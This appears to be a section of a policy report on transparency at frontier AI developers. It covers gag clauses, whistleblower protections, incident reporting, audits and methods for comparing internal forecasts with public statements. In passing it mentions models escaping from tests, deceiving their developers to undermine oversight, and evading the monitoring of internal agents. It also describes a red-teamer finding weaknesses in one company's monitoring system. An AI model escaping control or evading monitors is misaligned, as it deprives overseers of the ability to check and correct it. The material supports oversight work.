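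Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, so they don't prove that he lied. But the contracts made former employees' silence misleading. Before May 2024, someone who noticed how few of them criticised OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that most had left happy. In July 2024, a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

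### What still keeps employees quiet

Developers still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, which they need to keep their training methods from competitors and their weaknesses from attackers. The agreements also make honest warnings vaguer. An engineer can usually tell the public that she is frightened, but not which test result frightened her. Critics of Jacob Coxon complained that he gave no specific examples, and anyone who keeps to such an agreement is likely to leave them out too.

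Press offices also limit what the public hears. Large companies generally expect staff to ask permission before they talk to journalists, and some want to approve a podcast before it comes out. An employee who says something too alarming is more likely to be refused permission for her next interview than to be fired. So which researchers the public hears from most often depends partly on whom their employers trust to be careful.

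Other insiders hold back by choice. Some of the staff who spoke to Gladstone AI feared losing their influence over decisions, and loyalty can have the same effect. Someone who joined a company because she thinks it is the most careful developer has a reason not to embarrass it, even when it is careless, because doing so might help a less careful competitor.

People may also stay silent because they disagree. A safety researcher who never calls for a ban on superintelligence may be hiding her opinion, or she may think a ban would fail.

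Retaliation is hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either, which could make some of them more cautious about speaking up.

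### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society.

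The signers demanded that companies stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, encourage open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also demanded that companies not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that staff already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, and that leaks could help hostile countries. The spokesperson also argued that 92% of the Fortune 500 used OpenAI's tools and wouldn't if the tools weren't safe or capable. Commercial success is some evidence that a product works, but very little evidence about the future systems that worried the signers. The hotline met only part of the second demand because its reports went to the company, and the signers had complained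 that they could voice concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would judge whether the other channels had failed, and someone who judged badly could publish instructions for an attack. The signers limited the demand by agreeing to use an anonymous process first if one existed. Since then, companies have dropped some gag clauses, and California has required large developers to set up anonymous internal channels. No American law gives employees a general right to take confidential safety information to the press.

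### Whose warnings the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. These laws work reasonably well for fraud but badly for AI, because few laws forbid the things that worry insiders, such as testing a powerful model in a poorly secured environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. In August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act. In the US Senate, Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties have proposed the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would apply nationwide.

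| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers able to act | In force |
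| New York's labour law | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | In force |
| EU whistleblower rules | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company and the authorities; in some cases the public | In force for the AI Act since 2 August |
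| Grassley's bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger; weak security against theft of AI | Regulators, Congress, the attorney general, managers able to act | Not passed |

These rules can leave an employee with a serious concern unprotected. Suppose Maya trains models at a developer in Texas and thinks the company's new internal model has a 20% chance of escaping from its tests and doing $200 million of damage to other companies' computers. She doesn't know of any law her employer has broken. If she writes to a federal agency and her employer fires her, she may have no claim. She would have little more protection in California, because assessing risk isn't her job and the damage is below the $1 billion threshold. She would have a better case in New York, but she would still have to argue that an attack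 on computers endangers public health or safety. If she posted her warning on X, none of the American rules in the table would protect her.

Grassley's bill would close much of this gap. Under it, Maya could tell a regulator or a member of Congress that her employer was not responding properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, as long as she reasonably believed this. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them.

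If the company fired Maya anyway, she could complain to the Labor Department and, after 180 days without a final decision, ask for a jury trial. She would have to show that her warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her regardless. That rule addresses disputes like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, because it shifts much of the burden of proof to the side that has the records. If Maya won, she would get her job back and double the pay she had lost. She could not sign these rights away in a contract.

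The bill might not protect a warning about extinction, however. It takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that covers federal employees. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a danger is less specific if the harm is speculative or far in the future. An employee who told Congress that superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years might lose on that ground, while one who reported a broken shutdown switch would probably win. Under the court's test, warnings that officials can check are more likely to be protected, but many insiders are most afraid of systems that don't exist yet.

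European rules are broader in that they protect a worker who goes public if the authorities don't act on a report in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think the public is in imminent danger. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a dangerous practice that is lawful in Texas may be a breach in Europe. It is much less clear how far these rules help an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the relevant knowledge is.

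In America, an employee who thinks her company has misled investors about a risk can also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that Grassley's bill offers no reward. Employees can also report exaggerated claims to the SEC, which has already settled charges against two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI.

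In late September, Grassley tried to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. It had the backing of 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any proposal that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

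### What developers must publish or report

Disclosure laws rely less on individual employees to inform the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

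SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could apply to a company that exaggerated a danger as well as to one that hid it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter a company more than the fine. Because of the good-faith exception, the state would need evidence of what the company knew.

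SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's oversight outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI took 75 days to acknowledge its posts on a German wiki. Because the posts hurt nobody, SB 53 may not have required a report. The reports are confidential, and the public will see only anonymized annual summaries.

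When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and must give the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Officials in two states should therefore soon know much more than the public does. This is an improvement if the officials have the staff to understand the reports, but citizens will have to trust the officials instead of the companies.

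Congress may replace these state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside verification, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The office of co-author Lori Trahan said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since been reworking it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. The new version would also extend incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

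### Letting outsiders look

A company writes its own reports, so someone else has to check them. Illinois's frontier safety law provides for audits. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would require audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

An auditor can check what a company has published against its records. If a risk report says the company monitors all its internal agents, the auditor can ask for the logs and find out whether it monitors 100% of them or 60%. She is much less able to settle whether the remaining risk is "low", because that is a matter of judgment. She may also depend on the company for her next contract, as financial auditors do, and the public may see only her conclusion.

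The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September would go further, and Altman has said that OpenAI will have them too. An embedded evaluator could see a bad result the day it arrived and hear engineers argue about it before the company wrote its official version. No other check would come as close to revealing a difference between what staff say to one another and what the company publishes.

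Anthropic gave David Rein of METR access to part of its system for monitoring its internal agents, and in three weeks of attacking it he found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Anthropic's own engineers had presumably tried to find those weaknesses, so the discovery is better evidence that the company missed them than that it hid them. For a later report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

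The companies still decide which outsiders to admit and what they may see, as OpenAI did for the review of the Hugging Face break-in. An embedded evaluator who needs permission to publish can make a company safer without informing the public any better. The most important terms of her contract would cover what she could say if she disagreed with the company and whether it could then remove her.

Two federal initiatives also depend on the companies' consent. In June President Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order calls for classified tests, so the public may never see the results. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee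 at each company. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

The Federal Trade Commission can use civil demands to require a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It can then compare the company's advertisements with its internal test results. It can act against inflated claims as well as false reassurance, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

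However, the commission keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation. The public usually learns something only if the commission sues, settles or publishes a report. The commission's leaders are political appointees of a president who has called fears about AI a hoax, so a decision not to sue would be weak evidence that the files contained nothing bad.

### What to ask about models that nobody outside can use

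Companies' internal models are the hardest for outsiders to check. Charnock and colleagues studied what developers should say about models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. Their study includes models that the company also sells, because a model with access to the training system can do damage that it can't do in a customer's browser.

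Their proposed questions cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has and who is in charge. They would put four questions first:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the system that trains new models does a human expert review, and how?

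The answer to the last question would be a number that an auditor could check. If a company made 10,000 such changes in a quarter and experts reviewed 30% of them, no expert had reviewed the other 7,000. Readers might still disagree about whether this was dangerous, because most of the 7,000 could be trivial, but they would be arguing about a fact rather than the meaning of "oversight".

Charnock and colleagues want AI companies to report on their internal use of models every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Companies that reported only when they released a model might leave out internal uses unrelated to a product. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive details.

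Public disclosure also has risks. A company that disclosed how much computing power it gave its internal models could reveal its strategy and alarm competitors into speeding up. Details of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. A company might also avoid examining itself closely if it had to publish what it found. One with mediocre safeguards could see that a competitor's were worse and decide its own were good enough.

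Delays and summaries would reduce some of these drawbacks, but companies would still have an incentive to avoid looking, which is serious because the reports depend on their own investigations. The paper doesn't estimate how much staff and money this would take, but says most would probably be needed at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider could check, but they think it would have little incentive to mislead because a written report could be used against it later. This seems too optimistic. A report can hurt a company only if somebody eventually obtains the records that contradict it, and the commercial pressure to sound safe comes much sooner. Their proposal is more convincing if an embedded evaluator or auditor checks a sample of the answers.

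### Comparing internal forecasts with public statements

Researchers have measured a gap of this kind in the oil industry. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined how well ExxonMobil's own scientists had predicted climate change in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They reviewed 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that the company's researchers had written or co-written, and compared every global temperature projection they could find with the temperatures later measured.

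Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of adjusting for differences between expected and actual emissions. On average, the company's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched independent scientists' forecasts at the time. The projections had an average skill score of 72%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

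Meanwhile the company's leaders were telling the public that nobody could make such forecasts. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". Supran and Oreskes had found in an earlier study that about 80% of the company's internal documents that took a position accepted that humans were warming the planet, but only 12% of its newspaper advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled people, and it is right that its scientists published much of their research in journals. The gap was between what specialists could read and what everybody else saw, much like the gap between a system card and an advertisement for a chatbot.

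A similar study of an AI company would start with dated internal forecasts about a particular model, such as the chance that it would escape from a test or help an amateur make a weapon. Researchers would compare each forecast with what the company told the public about that model in the same month. Suppose staff put the chance of a serious escape at 1%, 6% and 15% for three successive models, and the company called all three risks "low". Its public statements would have concealed a fifteenfold increase, even if each statement was defensible. The same method would expose an exaggeration if staff had put the risk at 0.1% while an executive warned Congress of imminent disaster.

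The second half of the method is harder to apply to AI than to climate change. Global temperature is a single quantity that scientists measure every year, and the physics behind the forecasts was well established. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the same way, because it stays unresolved until extinction happens, and then nobody would be left to score it. Researchers could score forecasts of smaller events, such as escapes and test results. Because these events happen sooner, a study might need only two or three years of records, rather than the decades the climate team needed.

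ExxonMobil's advertisements cast doubt on whether the problem existed, while the heads of several AI developers have signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A study of AI developers would therefore look for differences of degree between public statements and private concerns, which are easier to dispute. Climate scientists outside ExxonMobil could also make their own forecasts with public data, whereas outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model.

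The main obstacle is still access to internal records. Journalists, archives and the company itself made the ExxonMobil documents public, often decades after its scientists wrote them. AI companies discuss much of their work in chat messages that they may later delete. Regulators could require the companies to keep dated internal forecasts for each major model and release them after, say, three years, when the commercial secrets in them would be worth much less.

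### Asking staff without exposing them

A list experiment can measure staff opinion now, without access to a developer's internal files. An independent pollster would show all staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A randomly chosen half would also see a sensitive statement, such as "My company's latest risk report makes its models sound safer than they are." If the average count were 2.1 without the sensitive statement and 2.5 with it, about 40% of staff would hold that view.

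To measure concealment, the pollster would also ask a third group directly. If only 25% of that group agreed, then about 15% of staff held the view but would not admit it. The pollster could test the opposite charge the same way, using the statement "My company makes its models sound more dangerous than they are." Neither result would show that the staff were right about the danger.

Privacy makes the answers less precise. Counts on a list of four or five typically vary from person to person by about one. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be

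1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.20,

so the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A direct question to the same 400 people would have a margin of about five points. To get that precision from lists, the pollster would need about 3,100 people in each group, and a single developer might not be able to supply them.

Someone who agrees with all five statements reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one, so the pollster should include at least two harmless statements that the same person would rarely accept. Staff also have to believe that the company can't see individual answers, so its own personnel department can't run the survey.

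Political scientists have used the method where honesty is much riskier. In 2015 Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists to test whether Russians who told pollsters they supported Vladimir Putin meant it. The support estimated from the lists was within ten percentage points of the direct answers, so most people apparently meant it. In later work the team warned that people may undercount when a list is longer. That would make a hidden opinion look rarer than it is, so a low figure from an AI company would be only mildly reassuring.

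A list experiment also can't test Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in public than they feel. With a company's 20 senior executives split into two groups of ten, the margin of error would be about 88 percentage points. The only way to check what so few people believed is to read what they wrote to one another at the time.
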